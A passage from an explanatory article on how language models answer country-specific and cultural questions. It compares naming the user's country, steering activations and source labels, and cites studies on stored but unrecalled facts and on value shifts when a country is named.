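If a model answers correctly once the country is named, developers can fix the error without adding more text from that country. They can have the model ask where the user is, or supply the location and tell the model to use it only when the answer depends on it. Miao and colleagues' results suggest that the model should also work out the user's background before it answers. For facts such as emergency numbers, these methods cost less than retraining and don't cause errors for users elsewhere.

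Steering is harder to justify for such questions because it did worse than naming the country when there was one right answer. It also needs access to the model's activations, which users of most commercial models don't have. It is more promising for stories and other open writing, where variety matters. Source labels learned in pretraining, as in *MAPLE*, also let a model switch between countries, but developers have to add them before training.

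None of these methods can supply a fact the model never learned, and naming Nigeria wasn't enough for even the newest models to answer most questions about its statistics. *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026) found something similar with Korean users' questions about pictures. The share of errors caused by missing cultural knowledge rose from 12.7% to 19.0% after the researchers made vague questions explicit. For example, models identified orange bags beside a rural road as wasp traps, but they were sandbags for winter snow.

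Even when a question names the country, a wrong answer doesn't prove that the model lacks the fact. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They gave each model the original passage up to the point where the fact appeared and checked whether it could supply the fact. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 could do this for 95% to 98% of the facts. Without time to reason, they couldn't consistently answer ordinary questions about 25% to 33% of the facts. Across the models, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that a model had stored but couldn't recall directly.

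Developers should try letting the model reason, rewording the question and asking in the local language before they conclude that it needs more training. These methods are more likely to work for facts from Wikipedia, because developers tend to include it in training and often repeat it. A Kenyan county's school rules may appear in only one PDF. If that PDF wasn't in the training data, the model has to look the rules up or be trained on new text that contains them.

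Naming a country in the prompt is least reliable for shifting the values a model expresses. In Luther and Brown's survey, telling DeepSeek V3.1 that the person was from Japan reduced the distance between its scores and Japan's from 252 to 98. The same instruction moved GPT-5's scores much further from those of the United States (from 87 to 318) but barely closer to Japan's (from 255 to 253).
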